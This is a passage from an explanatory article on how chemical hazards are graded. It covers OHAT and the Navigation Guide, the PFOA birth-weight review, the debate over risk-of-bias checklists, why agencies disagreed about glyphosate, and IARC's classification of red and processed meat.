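The rat experiments therefore start at "high". The cohort studies start at "moderate" because the first hearing test shows the workers could still hear well when the exposure began. The surveys start at "low" because some people may have lost their hearing before they were exposed to the preservative.

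Reviewers can lower a rating for five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** most of the studies have flaws that could distort their results.
- **Unexplained inconsistency:** the results differ widely, and differences in the populations or methods don't explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies don't quite address the question, for instance because they used fish or stopped too early.
- **Imprecision:** the confidence intervals are very wide.
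- **Publication bias:** there are strong signs that some results never reached print.

They can raise it for four:

- **Large effect:** the effect is too big for confounding to be a likely explanation.
- **Dose-response relationship:** the effect changes with exposure in a consistent pattern.
- **Residual confounding:** any remaining bias would probably have hidden the effect, so the true effect may be larger.
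- **Consistency:** different species, populations or types of study give the same result.

OHAT added the last of these to GRADE's list. It did not adopt GRADE's numerical guide to a large effect, a relative risk above 2. Many environmental effects are much smaller for any one person but matter across a population. Lead, for example, lowers average IQ only slightly, but that moves many more children into the lowest part of the range.

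Reviewers may not lower a rating twice for the same fault. If two faults are both borderline, they lower it once for the two together.

The cohort studies of the preservative drop one level because most of them lost track of many workers. They regain it because hearing loss rises steadily with the amount of preservative in the blood, so they finish at "moderate". The results of the three surveys conflict for no apparent reason, so the surveys drop to "very low". The rat experiments lose one level for risk of bias and another for imprecision, because the groups were small, and finish at "low". Reviewers rely mainly on the best-rated studies in each evidence stream, so confidence in the human evidence is "moderate".

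### Steps 6 and 7: from confidence to a hazard category

Step 6 mostly relabels the confidence ratings. High, moderate or low confidence that the substance has an effect becomes a high, moderate or low level of evidence. Very low confidence and a complete lack of studies are both called "inadequate evidence".

Another level, "evidence of no health effect", requires high confidence. Cohort studies start at "moderate" at best, so even several excellent ones that find no harm can't reach this level unless something raises their rating. OHAT borrows an example from GRADE of how a rating could rise. After publicity about a supposed link between vaccines and autism, parents of autistic children were more likely than others to remember their child's vaccinations. This difference in recall should have produced a false association, but two observational studies found none, which raises confidence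 that there is no effect.

In step 7, reviewers combine the human and animal levels, using a matrix that OHAT prints as Figure 8 of its handbook. A substance is "known", "presumed" or "suspected" to be a hazard to humans, "not classifiable", or "not identified" as a hazard. If the animal evidence is low or inadequate, the category depends on the human evidence:

| Human evidence of an effect | Hazard category |
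|---|---|
| High | Known |
| Moderate | Presumed or suspected |
| Low | Not classifiable |

Stronger animal evidence can lead to a higher category. If one stream is inadequate, reviewers treat it as "low" and rely on the other. "Not identified" requires a high level of evidence that the substance has no effect in people, with support from animal studies.

The preservative has moderate human evidence and low animal evidence, so it could be rated either "presumed" or "suspected". Under a clarification OHAT made in 2019, reviewers choose between the two by asking whether new studies would be likely to change the conclusion. A few good studies with large effects or large populations point to "presumed", while a few with small populations or small effects point to "suspected". The four cohort studies are small and lost track of many workers, so a large new study could easily change the conclusion,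 and the preservative is rated "suspected to be a hazard to humans".

Mechanistic evidence can still change the hazard category. If laboratory work showed that the preservative kills the sensory cells of the inner ear, the reviewers might raise it to "presumed". OHAT doesn't require such evidence. It has rules for nearly every judgement about human and animal studies, but in 2019 it had no structured way to rate mechanistic evidence, so reviewers weighed it case by case.

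### Why the dose comes last

The rats in the example may have received a thousand times as much preservative as any carpenter, but this does not affect the hazard category. OHAT does not lower its confidence in an animal study because the dose was high, or in a human study because workers were exposed to much more than the public. It does lower confidence for some other mismatches, such as an unusual route of administration.

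OHAT compares the dose with human exposure only after it has identified a hazard, when it sets a "level of concern". It combines the hazard category with information on how much of the substance people take in and what their bodies do with it. The five-point scale runs from "negligible" to "serious" concern. OHAT might have serious concern about workers who spray the preservative and negligible concern about people who sit on treated benches.

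This order has practical advantages. Exposure varies between groups and over time, so a category that depended on it would need constant revision. Comparing animal and human doses is also difficult, because the amount that reaches an organ depends on species, age, diet and route of exposure. If reviewers had to settle that comparison first, they might never finish assessing the hazard.

The category leaves out the dose at which a substance causes harm, which readers badly need to know. A substance that harms rats at everyday human doses and one that harms them only at enormous doses can both be "presumed" hazards. OHAT assumes that effects in mammals are relevant to people unless there is compelling evidence against it, so a critic who thinks that a huge dose overwhelmed the animals has to supply that evidence. By contrast, in the Globally Harmonized System, an international scheme for labelling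 chemicals, the classification for damage to specific organs can depend on the dose at which animals showed severe effects.

OHAT's order makes sense if readers get both conclusions together, because a reader who sees only "presumed to be a hazard to humans" has to guess at the dose. But the second conclusion, the level of concern, has had less attention. The National Toxicology Program planned to update its method for setting these levels in 2016 or 2017, and its 2019 handbook still listed the update as forthcoming.

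### The Navigation Guide

The Navigation Guide is a similar method from outside government, although some of the 22 people who began to develop it in 2009 worked for government agencies. It has four steps, as Woodruff and Sutton (2014), in *The Navigation Guide Systematic Review Methodology*, explain:

1. Specify the study question.
2. Select the evidence.
3. Rate the quality and strength of the evidence.
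4. Grade the strength of the recommendations.

The third step covers most of what OHAT does in its steps 3 to 7. It ends with one of five statements: the substance is "known to be toxic", "probably toxic", "possibly toxic", "not classifiable" or "probably not toxic". Reviewers consider exposure, safer alternatives, costs, and people's values and preferences only in the fourth step. Two people can agree that a chemical is toxic and still disagree about whether to replace it, and separating the steps makes clear which question they disagree on.

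The Navigation Guide starts every body of human observational studies at "moderate", whereas GRADE starts them at "low" and OHAT sets the starting rating by study design. Woodruff and Sutton justify starting at "moderate" by arguing that, without trials, observational studies are the best human evidence environmental health will ever have. They also cite a 2008 US Institute of Medicine panel's conclusion that such studies are generally the most appropriate way to investigate the causes of disease.

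The second reason is better than the first, which is that nobody can run a trial. That explains why reviewers need observational studies, but it doesn't reduce confounding. The choice of starting rating may matter less than it seems, because reviewers can lower the rating of weak studies later. Woodruff and Sutton acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether a uniform starting rating and OHAT's varied ones lead to different final ratings.

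The two methods also treat financial conflicts of interest differently. The Navigation Guide rates them as a separate risk of bias, because research on tobacco, drugs and medical procedures has found that, on average, the source of funding influences the results. OHAT records who paid for a study and considers this when looking for selective reporting or publication bias, but doesn't rate it separately. One of its concerns is that newer studies could look worse than older ones merely because journals now require authors to disclose their funding.

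Researchers other than its founders have since adopted the method. *The effect of occupational exposure to noise on ischaemic heart disease* used it in a review for the WHO and International Labour Organization's estimates of work-related disease.

### PFOA and fetal growth

The Navigation Guide was first used to assess whether exposure to PFOA, one of the two industrial chemicals that IARC graded in 2023, reduces growth before birth. Johnson, Sutton and colleagues (2014), in *The Navigation Guide*, screened about 3,000 records and found 18 relevant human studies. They pooled nine of these, covering 4,149 births. They couldn't include most of the others because of how those studies reported their results.

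For each additional nanogram of PFOA per millilitre (ng/mL) of blood serum or plasma, birth weight was 18.9 g lower (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 29.8 g). That is about 0.5% of the weight of a 3,500 g baby. Median levels in the pooled studies ranged from 1.2 to 5.2 ng/mL. If the relationship is a straight line, a level of 5 ng/mL would correspond to a birth weight about 95 g lower than with no exposure.

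The reviewers found no reason to lower or raise the initial rating, so the quality of the human evidence remained "moderate". Then they rated its strength, using definitions modelled on IARC's. They chose "sufficient", because they were reasonably confident that chance, bias and confounding did not explain the result and thought new studies were unlikely to overturn it. To check whether one more study could change the answer, they added a hypothetical study as precise as the best real one. It would have had to find that each nanogram *increased* birth weight by 18 g before the pooled confidence interval included zero. This test is useful, but it can't detect a bias that all the existing studies share.

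A companion paper, also titled *The Navigation Guide* (Lam, Koustas and colleagues, 2014), combined this rating with the evidence from 21 animal studies. The reviewers started the mammal evidence at "high" and lowered it one level, mostly because the researchers hadn't reported precautions such as blinding. They also rated the strength of the mammal evidence "sufficient", and concluded that PFOA is "known to be toxic" to human reproduction and development.

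That conclusion did not depend on the animal studies. As in IARC's system, sufficient human evidence leads to the highest category regardless of the animal evidence. If the human evidence had been only "limited", sufficient animal evidence would have put PFOA in the "probably toxic" category, and anything weaker would have put it in "possibly toxic".

Under OHAT's rules, moderate confidence in human studies, without useful animal evidence, leads to "presumed" or "suspected", never "known". The Navigation Guide can go from "moderate" quality to "known" because it rates the strength of evidence separately from its quality. The two methods could therefore put the same evidence in different categories, so a reader can't compare their categories by name alone.

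The animal studies also show how hard it is to account for dose. Lam and colleagues had too little data to convert the animals' doses into equivalent human blood levels, so they limited their pooled analysis to mice that received less than 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, and found consistently lower birth weights. In the mammal data outside that analysis, offspring were generally slightly heavier at lower doses, though mostly not significantly so in statistical terms, and lighter at higher doses.

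The team did not have the resources for the fourth step, so it made no recommendation. Like OHAT, it had a well-developed method for identifying the hazard but a much less tested one for what follows. The review was still more explicit than the 14 earlier reviews of PFOA that Woodruff and Sutton compared it with. None of those had systematically assessed the risk of bias in individual studies, and most gave vague answers. One called PFOA a known developmental toxicant without specifying how it had searched for studies or chosen them.

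### Can a checklist throw away good evidence?

Johnson and colleagues excluded one large study from the pooled result for birth weight because they rated its exposure assessment as having a "probably high" risk of bias. The study covered more than 4,000 births in Ohio and West Virginia, where PFOA levels were unusually high. It received that rating because its researchers had estimated the mothers' past blood levels with a model instead of measuring them.

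That study found a reduction of only 0.185 g per ng/mL, about a hundredth of the pooled estimate. When the reviewers added it as a check, the pooled estimate fell from 18.9 g to 15.4 g (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 26.5 g), and the share of the variation between studies that chance could not explain rose from 38% to 72%. The pooled estimate fell so little partly because the pooling method gives large studies less extra weight when results disagree.

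The conclusion did not change, but the disagreement is informative. The model's estimates of the mothers' exposure may be wrong, or PFOA's effect per nanogram may be much smaller at high levels, in which case the straight line is wrong. A rating of "probably high risk" can't show which explanation is right, because it records only that a flaw may exist, not how far or in which direction it moved the result.

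The main criticism of rating studies by checklist is that observational studies almost always have some flaw, so reviewers who discard every study with a bad mark may lose some of the most informative ones. Exposure is an especially common weakness. Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, point out that exposure varies widely in intensity, frequency and duration, and that conditions often differ from site to site. Two flaws in a study may also bias its result in opposite directions, so a study with two bad marks could be closer to the truth than a study with one.

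Some critics also object to the standard of comparison. According to *Risk of Bias Assessments and Evidence Syntheses for Observational Epidemiologic Studies* (2020), some tools treat a hypothetical randomized trial as the gold standard. One is ROBINS-E, a newer tool for studies of exposures. In *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool* (2018), Bero, Chartres and colleagues tried an early version on 74 studies and had practical difficulties with the comparison to an ideal trial. Woodruff, Sutton and Lam were coauthors, so some of this criticism comes from people who favor checklists.

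The objections continued after the tool's developers published it. Steenland, Straif and colleagues (2025), including IARC's Mary Schubauer-Berigan, expressed concern in *Robins-E risk of bias tool* about how reviewers should use the tool and how it fits with other ways of combining evidence. Nearly all of them had taken part in early discussions and trials of the tool.

OHAT has faced a similar criticism. It can sort studies into three tiers by their risk of bias and exclude the tier with the highest risk. Some commenters said this resembled a scoring system, which Cochrane, a network that reviews medical treatments, advises against. OHAT replied that it doesn't add up points. A study falls into the excluded tier only if it has a high risk of bias on the key questions, which usually concern exposure, outcome and confounding, and on most of the other questions. OHAT argues that this keeps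 more studies than a rule that excludes them for a single fault.

Reviewers judge studies with or without a checklist, but a checklist makes them do it consistently and in public. *How credible are the study results?* argues that hazard assessments need consistent and transparent methods for judging individual studies. An expert who dislikes a study's result can easily find a reason to ignore it, and without written ratings nobody else would know. Because the PFOA team published its ratings and its alternative calculation, outsiders can see what the missing study would have changed.

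Both sides have a point, and reviewers can address both by rating every study and reporting the result with and without the doubtful ones. OHAT recommends this kind of check, but it also allows reviewers to save time and money by excluding poor studies before extracting their data. It admits that this makes the check impossible, and the criticism is strongest in those cases.

### What changed in 2025

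The National Toxicology Program also prepares the Report on Carcinogens, a list, required by Congress, of substances "known" or "reasonably anticipated" to be human carcinogens. The *NTP Report on Carcinogens Handbook on Methods for Conducting Cancer Hazard Evaluations* (2025) describes the report's methods and replaced a 2015 edition. This handbook applies to cancer and does not replace OHAT's handbook.

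The largest change is a systematic method for assessing mechanistic studies, which OHAT still lacked in 2019. The guidance on combining human, animal and mechanistic evidence is also clearer. The criteria for listing a substance date from 1996 and are still used.

Other changes partly address the objections of checklist critics. Reviewers now put more emphasis on how much a bias would affect a study's findings, and the handbook includes a formula, named after Steenland, for adjusting results for bias. Reviewers judge how informative each study is, including its sensitivity as well as its risk of bias. A study with few flaws may still provide little information if very few participants had much exposure. Whitney Arroyave, who managed the handbook project, also signed the 2025 letter about ROBINS-E.

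In a few cases the programme may skip most of this work and apply its listing criteria directly to a peer-reviewed assessment by another authority, such as IARC.

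## Why agencies disagreed about glyphosate

Glyphosate is a weedkiller best known as the active ingredient in Roundup. American farms used about 280 million pounds of it a year from 2012 to 2018, according to NIEHS. In March 2015, IARC placed it in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". Over the next two years, European regulators, a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached much more reassuring conclusions.

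The usual explanation, that IARC assessed the hazard and everyone else assessed the risk, doesn't fully account for the disagreement. Lincoln Daily News gave it as one of the reasons in November 2015. That difference alone would allow both conclusions to be right, because glyphosate could cause cancer at some level of exposure and still pose little risk at the levels regulators considered. But the same article quoted Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, welcoming a European finding that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*, which directly contradicts IARC's assessment.

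### What each agency concluded

IARC's Working Group rated the human evidence "limited" because studies had linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of cancers of the white blood cells, but hadn't ruled out other explanations. The group rated the animal evidence "sufficient" and found strong evidence that glyphosate damages DNA and causes oxidative stress, two of the ten key characteristics of carcinogens. In the monograph, IARC based the Group 2A grade on the human and animal ratings and cited the mechanistic evidence as support. IARC (2015) called the grade a hazard classification in a Q&A.

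The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which reviews pesticides for the European Union, announced its conclusions in *Glyphosate* (2015) and *Glyphosate* (2023). EFSA's overview of the EU's reviews, also titled *Glyphosate*, includes the 2022 decision by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which decides how the EU should classify chemicals. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Contradicting IARC, World Health Organization says glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer* (2016) reproduces the conclusion of the WHO/FAO panel on pesticide residues in food. The EPA's wording comes from *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that disputes the EPA's conclusion.

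| Agency | Conclusion | Statement about |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | "probably carcinogenic to humans" | Hazard |
| EFSA, 2015 | "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans" | Hazard |
| WHO/FAO panel, 2016 | "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans from exposure through the diet" | Risk |
| EPA, 2017 | "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" | Hazard |
| ECHA, 2022 | Classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen "is not justified" | Hazard |
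| EFSA, 2023 | No "critical areas of concern" | Risk |

The usual explanation works well for the WHO/FAO panel. The panel limited its conclusion to food and cited the absence of carcinogenic potential in rodents "at human-relevant doses". It also said it could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses. Accepting that possibility is consistent with expecting no cancers from residues on bread.

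The explanation fails for ECHA, which asked nearly the same question as IARC. BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, points out that the EU classifies chemicals solely by their properties, regardless of how likely people are to come into contact with them. The EU's criteria also use IARC's definitions of "sufficient" and "limited" evidence, as EFSA noted in a reply to Christopher Portier, a scientist who had organized an open letter against its conclusion. If ECHA had agreed that the animal evidence was sufficient, it would normally have classified glyphosate as a "presumed" human carcinogen, and EU law generally bars such substances from pesticides. ECHA didn't choose the lower category, "suspected", either.

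The EPA's phrase is one of its standard descriptions of cancer hazards, but it can also depend on exposure. In a 2016 draft, the agency added "at doses relevant to human health risk assessment", which made the statement partly about risk.

The agencies disagreed more sharply about the animal evidence than about the human evidence, where they were closer than their conclusions suggest. In a fact sheet, EFSA (2015) reported that all but one of the member states' experts thought neither the human nor the animal data demonstrated that glyphosate causes cancer. IARC didn't think the human data demonstrated it either, which is why it rated the human evidence "limited".

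### Published and unpublished studies

Regulators rely heavily on the animal tests that companies must run before they can sell a pesticide. Many of those tests are private, so IARC leaves them out. EFSA said it had assessed more evidence than IARC, including key studies IARC had not considered.

The Working Group did see a summary of many company studies in a 2015 review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist. The article covered 14 long-term rodent experiments, seven of which had never been public. The Working Group set those seven aside because the article and its supplement left out details such as survival, statistical methods or how the laboratory had examined the tissue.

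Three of the missing studies were on mice, and their results were mixed. One reported no significant increase in tumours. In another, malignant lymphoma rose from 10 of 50 undosed males to 19 of 50 at the highest dose. In the third, it rose from none of 51 males to 5 of 51. These results come from summaries, which the Working Group had good reason to distrust, so they aren't conclusive. But they make it hard to argue that IARC reached its grade by leaving out reassuring evidence.

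If IARC accepted private studies, outsiders would have to trust its account of what they contained, but by refusing them it may exclude large, careful experiments. The draft EU assessment also omitted several human studies that IARC's monograph included, though the EU added them later.

### Pure glyphosate and commercial products

Farmers and gardeners spray products that contain glyphosate and other ingredients, called co-formulants, some of which help the glyphosate get into the plant. The EU assesses glyphosate by itself and leaves the assessment of each product to the member states. IARC considered both glyphosate alone and the products that contain it.

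EFSA thought the distinction between glyphosate and the products that contain it was the main reason for the disagreement. Some of those products damaged DNA in tests while glyphosate alone did not, so EFSA suspected the other ingredients, called co-formulants. If EFSA is right, a study of farmers who used Roundup might reveal a real hazard that has little to do with glyphosate.

IARC disagreed and rated the evidence of DNA damage "strong" for both pure glyphosate and the products. It also relied on a study of communities that aircraft had sprayed with glyphosate products. In three of four areas, signs of chromosome damage in residents' blood cells were significantly more common after spraying. The study can't separate the effects of glyphosate from those of the co-formulants.

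EFSA's explanation is reasonable for the human studies and some of the mechanistic ones. It can't explain the disagreement about animal tumours, because IARC based its "sufficient" rating on experiments with pure glyphosate.

### Two ways to count tumours

The Working Group and EFSA's reviewers assessed data from some of the same mice but disagreed, partly for statistical reasons, about whether glyphosate had given the mice cancer.

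In one experiment, four groups of 50 male mice ate 0, 100, 300 or 1,000 mg of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day for two years. Four males in the top-dose group and none in the other groups developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels.

A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the undosed group. Suppose glyphosate has no effect and four tumours fall at random among the 100 mice in these two groups. All four will land in the dosed group about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A trend test uses all the groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. If four tumours fall at random among all 200 mice, they will all land in the top-dose group only about 0.4% of the time. Four tumours in the top-dose group and none in the others are therefore significant by the trend test but not by the pairwise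 test.

The second, older experiment found kidney tumours in 1 of 49 undosed males, and in 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50 males at increasing doses. The trend was again significant, but no single dosed group differed significantly from the undosed mice. These tumours are rare in this strain, and a historical database had only one case in 725 males. The EPA had worried about them in the 1980s and asked for a second opinion. The new reviewers found a tumour in the undosed group that the first pathologist had not counted, which weakened the trend (P rose from 0.016 to 0.034) but left it significant.

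The trend test uses more of the data, and I would not expect many statisticians to object to it in principle.

The stronger objection is that both experiments recorded many kinds of tumour in both sexes, and the more comparisons reviewers make, the more trends will appear by chance.

EFSA also considered tumours at high doses unreliable, because general poisoning might have caused them. That explanation is somewhat plausible for the kidney tumours, since the top-dose mice in that experiment weighed less than the others. It is less plausible for the blood-vessel tumours, because glyphosate did not affect weight or survival at any dose in that experiment. Even so, a dose of 1,000 mg per kilogram is 2,000 times the daily intake that EFSA considers acceptable for consumers. OHAT would make that comparison only after identifying a hazard.

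The evidence from rats is less convincing. In two experiments, males in some dosed groups had significantly more benign pancreatic tumours than undosed males. In one, 5 of 49 rats had such tumours at the lowest dose but only 2 of 50 at each higher dose. IARC acknowledged that neither experiment showed a dose-related trend and that the tumours did not appear to progress to cancer. EFSA's reviewers found no significant increase in tumours in any of the nine long-term rat studies they considered.

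### The studies of people

Most of the human evidence available in 2015 came from case-control studies that asked people about their past use of pesticides. A Canadian study of 517 men with non-Hodgkin lymphoma and 1,506 men without it found little difference in the odds of lymphoma between users and non-users of glyphosate. But men who had used it on more than two days a year had about twice the odds of men who had used it less (odds ratio 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 3.73).

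Confounding was a serious problem, because people who spray glyphosate often spray other chemicals. In a Swedish study of 910 patients, glyphosate users had twice the odds of lymphoma before adjustment for other exposures. After adjustment, the odds ratio fell to 1.51, and its interval (0.77 to 2.94) now included 1, meaning no effect. An earlier meta-analysis had combined six studies and estimated a relative risk of 1.5. The Working Group repeated it with the most fully adjusted Swedish results and got 1.3 (1.03 to 1.65).

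The Agricultural Health Study avoided one weakness of these studies by asking people about pesticides before they became ill. It recruited licensed pesticide applicators, most of them farmers, in Iowa and North Carolina in the 1990s. An early analysis found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but IARC argued in 2015 that the follow-up was too short for the study to outweigh the others.

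That argument weakened in 2018, when the study's researchers published an analysis with about a decade more follow-up. It covered 54,251 applicators, of whom 44,932 had used glyphosate. Among the quarter of users with the highest exposure, the rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma was 0.87 times the rate among people who had never used glyphosate (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20). The rate of acute myeloid leukaemia was 2.44 times as high in the same comparison, but the confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 6.32, so the difference could easily be chance. The study still relied on participants' own reports of what they had sprayed, and the researchers had to estimate later use for the many who did not complete the second questionnaire.

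A 2019 meta-analysis reached a different conclusion by focusing on the most exposed people in each study, because a real effect should be easiest to see there. It combined the new Agricultural Health Study results with five case-control studies and estimated a relative risk of 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75). The approach makes sense for identifying a hazard, but "most exposed" meant more than two days a year in one study and the top quarter of professional users in another. The increase also came from the case-control studies, which depend on people's memories of their exposure.

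The people in all these studies were exposed to glyphosate mostly at work. According to NIEHS, exposure is highest among manufacturers, professional applicators and farm workers, and is widespread but lower in the general population. IARC's human evidence is therefore mainly about people who spray glyphosate, while the WHO/FAO panel's conclusion is about people who eat food grown with it. Even a relative risk of 1.41 for heavy users would be very weak evidence about the risk to consumers.

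### Evidence since 2019

The Ramazzini Institute, an Italian research centre, tested pure glyphosate and two commercial products on rats and published the results in *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate* (2025). Exposure began before birth, through the mothers' drinking water, and continued for two years. Henderson (2026), in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*, reports that several kinds of malignant tumour became more common as the dose rose, and that the study suggested effects at or below doses the EU considers safe.

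This design addresses some of the older complaints. The highest dose, 50 mg per kilogram a day, was a twentieth of the top dose in the mouse experiment with the blood-vessel tumours. In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, the blogger Health Nerd (2026) replies that the increases were inconsistent and occurred mostly at that highest dose, which is still 100 times the EU's acceptable daily intake.

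The European Commission asked EFSA and ECHA to evaluate the study, and both agencies met the institute's researchers in December 2025. On 8 September 2026, ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee concluded that the study did not change its 2022 decision. Henderson reported that the committee's explanation would follow within a few months. The committee was again judging hazard, so differences in exposure cannot explain its conclusion.

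In late 2025, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a 2000 review by Williams, Kroes and Munro, which had found that Roundup posed no cancer risk to people. The editor was concerned that Monsanto employees had helped write the review without being credited, and that its conclusions about cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies. The retraction is a good reason to stop citing the review, but it is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer.

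In November 2026, NIEHS scientists released three preprints: a review of the animal studies, a review of the human studies and a summary of both. The US Department of Health and Human Services had requested the work. The summary concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the observed effects were generally small and that not all studies had replicated them.

Readers drew opposite conclusions. Gillam (2026), in *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*, emphasized the positive association with cancers of the blood and lymph system. Health Nerd emphasized that the two human studies NIEHS rated most highly showed no association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and that NIEHS could not reasonably rule out chance. Both points can be true, because a positive association that chance might explain is close to what IARC means by "limited" evidence.

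The reviews left a lot of room for interpretation because they did not grade the evidence. NIEHS's *Protocol Development* explains that the scientists originally planned to reach formal conclusions about the level of evidence, but dropped that step when they decided to write the reviews for journals. A grade would not have ended the argument, but it would have made it harder for both sides to cite the same document as support.

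### Criticism of IARC's process

Critics have also accused IARC of reaching its grade unfairly. Reuters compared a draft of the chapter on animal studies with the published version and found ten changes, according to Genetic Literacy Project, a website that has been critical of IARC. Each change removed a negative conclusion about whether glyphosate caused tumors or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. Reuters could not determine who made the changes.

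IARC replied that the article "severely distorts" the evaluation. It said that scientists revise drafts as they deliberate, and that most of the changes concerned the review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist. This is plausible because the published monograph gives reasons for setting aside the unpublished studies in that review, but outsiders can't check it because the drafts are confidential.

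Another complaint concerns Aaron Blair, who chaired the Working Group and was also a researcher on the Agricultural Health Study, a large public study. In 2015 he knew of newer results from that study that showed no link with lymphoma, but IARC's rule against unpublished results kept them out of the evaluation. He later testified that they would have made a Group 2A classification less likely.

Critics also point to Portier, who became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto soon after the meeting. He had attended as an Invited Specialist and took no part in the grading. Monsanto had a much larger financial interest, and it commissioned its own expert reviews after IARC's announcement. The journal that published those reviews later attached expressions of concern to them. These conflicts are good reasons to check each side's work, but they aren't evidence of whether the mouse tumours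 were real.

The WHO's two apparently contradictory announcements, a year apart, may have confused the public more than any of this. Under the 2026 procedure, IARC and WHO headquarters agree in advance on when to make announcements and should explain, where appropriate, how a hazard grade relates to a risk assessment.

### What the grade did in law

IARC's grade led almost automatically to a listing in California. A state law, Proposition 65, requires California to publish a list of carcinogens and incorporates IARC's findings. An IARC finding of sufficient evidence in animals is enough to put a substance on the list. California added glyphosate in July 2017 without first estimating how many cancers it would cause.

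Exposure matters at the next step, when businesses must warn people about a listed substance unless exposure is below a level that the state considers to pose no significant risk. For glyphosate, that level is 1.1 mg a day. Farming groups and Monsanto sued, and a federal court blocked the warning requirement for glyphosate, though the substance stayed on the list. An appeals court agreed in 2023 that the state could not force businesses to present a disputed scientific claim as if it were settled.

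The grade also helped start thousands of lawsuits. In 2018 a California jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and the courts later reduced the award to $20.5 million. In 2019 another jury awarded a couple more than $2 billion, and a judge cut that to about $87 million. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto in 2018, won other trials.

Jurors had to decide whether Roundup had probably caused one person's cancer, which is different from asking whether it can cause cancer or how often it does. Suppose the 2019 meta-analysis is right and heavy users have 1.41 times the usual risk of lymphoma. Glyphosate would then be responsible for about 29% of the lymphomas among them, so a plaintiff would need further evidence to show that it had probably caused their own.

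One of these cases reached the Supreme Court. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not put a cancer warning on the label. On 25 June 2026 the Court ruled 7 to 2 for Monsanto (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

The case depended on a federal law that bars states from imposing pesticide label requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and manufacturers can't change an approved label without the agency's permission. The majority therefore held that a state could not penalize Monsanto for leaving the warning out. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the real federal requirement was the law's general ban on misleading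 labels, and that Missouri's rule matched it.

The Court decided who controls the label, not whether glyphosate causes cancer, a point Maurin (2026) also makes in *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht*. The ruling blocks the main legal argument in the Roundup cases, but it doesn't make the EPA's view of the science any more likely to be correct. A federal appeals court had thrown out the agency's cancer finding in 2022, partly because the EPA had not followed its own guidelines. Gillam reports that Bayer is still completing a $7.25 billion class-action settlement.

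### What could change the grade

The EPA is reviewing glyphosate again. It plans to complete a new assessment of the chemical's risks to human health in late 2026 and then invite public comment.

IARC has not scheduled a re-evaluation of glyphosate. After the cannabis meeting in November 2026, IARC (2026) lists its next meeting, on lead and cadmium, for October 2027. The glyphosate grade still rests on the evidence available in 2015, before the Ramazzini rat study and the longer follow-up of the Agricultural Health Study.

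A new Working Group would use the 2019 rules, under which glyphosate would drop from Group 2A to Group 2B only if both the animal and the mechanistic ratings fell. If the group lowered only the animal rating, to "limited", the limited human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence would keep glyphosate in Group 2A. Glyphosate could move up to Group 1 without new studies of cancer in people if the animal evidence remained sufficient and the group found strong evidence of key characteristics in exposed people.

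## How the grades for meat and aspartame were misread

On 26 October 2015, seven months after grading glyphosate, IARC announced that it had put processed meat in Group 1 and red meat in Group 2A. Some newspapers reported that bacon was as big a threat as cigarettes. Many people thought the grades measured how dangerous meat was, rather than how strong the evidence was that it causes cancer. The dispute over glyphosate was different because the agencies disagreed about the evidence itself.

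### What IARC found about meat

Red meat here means unprocessed muscle meat from mammals, such as beef, pork and lamb. Processed meat is meat that producers have salted, cured, fermented or smoked, such as ham and most sausages. Bouvard, Loomis and colleagues (2015), in *Carcinogenicity of consumption of red and processed meat*, summarize the evaluation, in which 22 scientists considered more than 800 studies of people. Most of the evidence concerned colorectal cancer:

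| | Processed meat | Red meat |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort studies with a positive association | 12 of 18 | 7 of 14 |
| Case-control studies with a positive association | 6 of 9 | 7 of 15 |
| Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | 1.18 per 50 g a day (1.10 to 1.28) | 1.17 per 100 g a day (1.05 to 1.31) |
| Cancer in humans | Sufficient | Limited |
| Cancer in animals | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Mechanistic evidence | Moderate | Strong |
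| Group | 1 | 2A |

Both relative risks come from a meta-analysis of cohort studies. They are almost equal, but the figure for red meat applies to twice as much meat, so the association per gram was about twice as strong for processed meat.

Processed meat and red meat are in different groups because the evidence that they cause cancer differs in strength. The link between processed meat and colorectal cancer was consistent across different populations, which made chance, bias and confounding unlikely explanations. For red meat, several of the best studies found no clear association, and people who eat a lot of it may also differ in the rest of their diet and habits.

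Sandman (2016), in *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication*, reports that 15 of the 22 scientists in IARC's Working Group voted to put processed meat in Group 1, while the other seven abstained or preferred a different group. If the Working Group had rated the human evidence "limited", IARC's current table would put processed meat in Group 2B, below red meat, because the animal and mechanistic evidence was too weak to move it to a higher group.

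### What an 18% increase means

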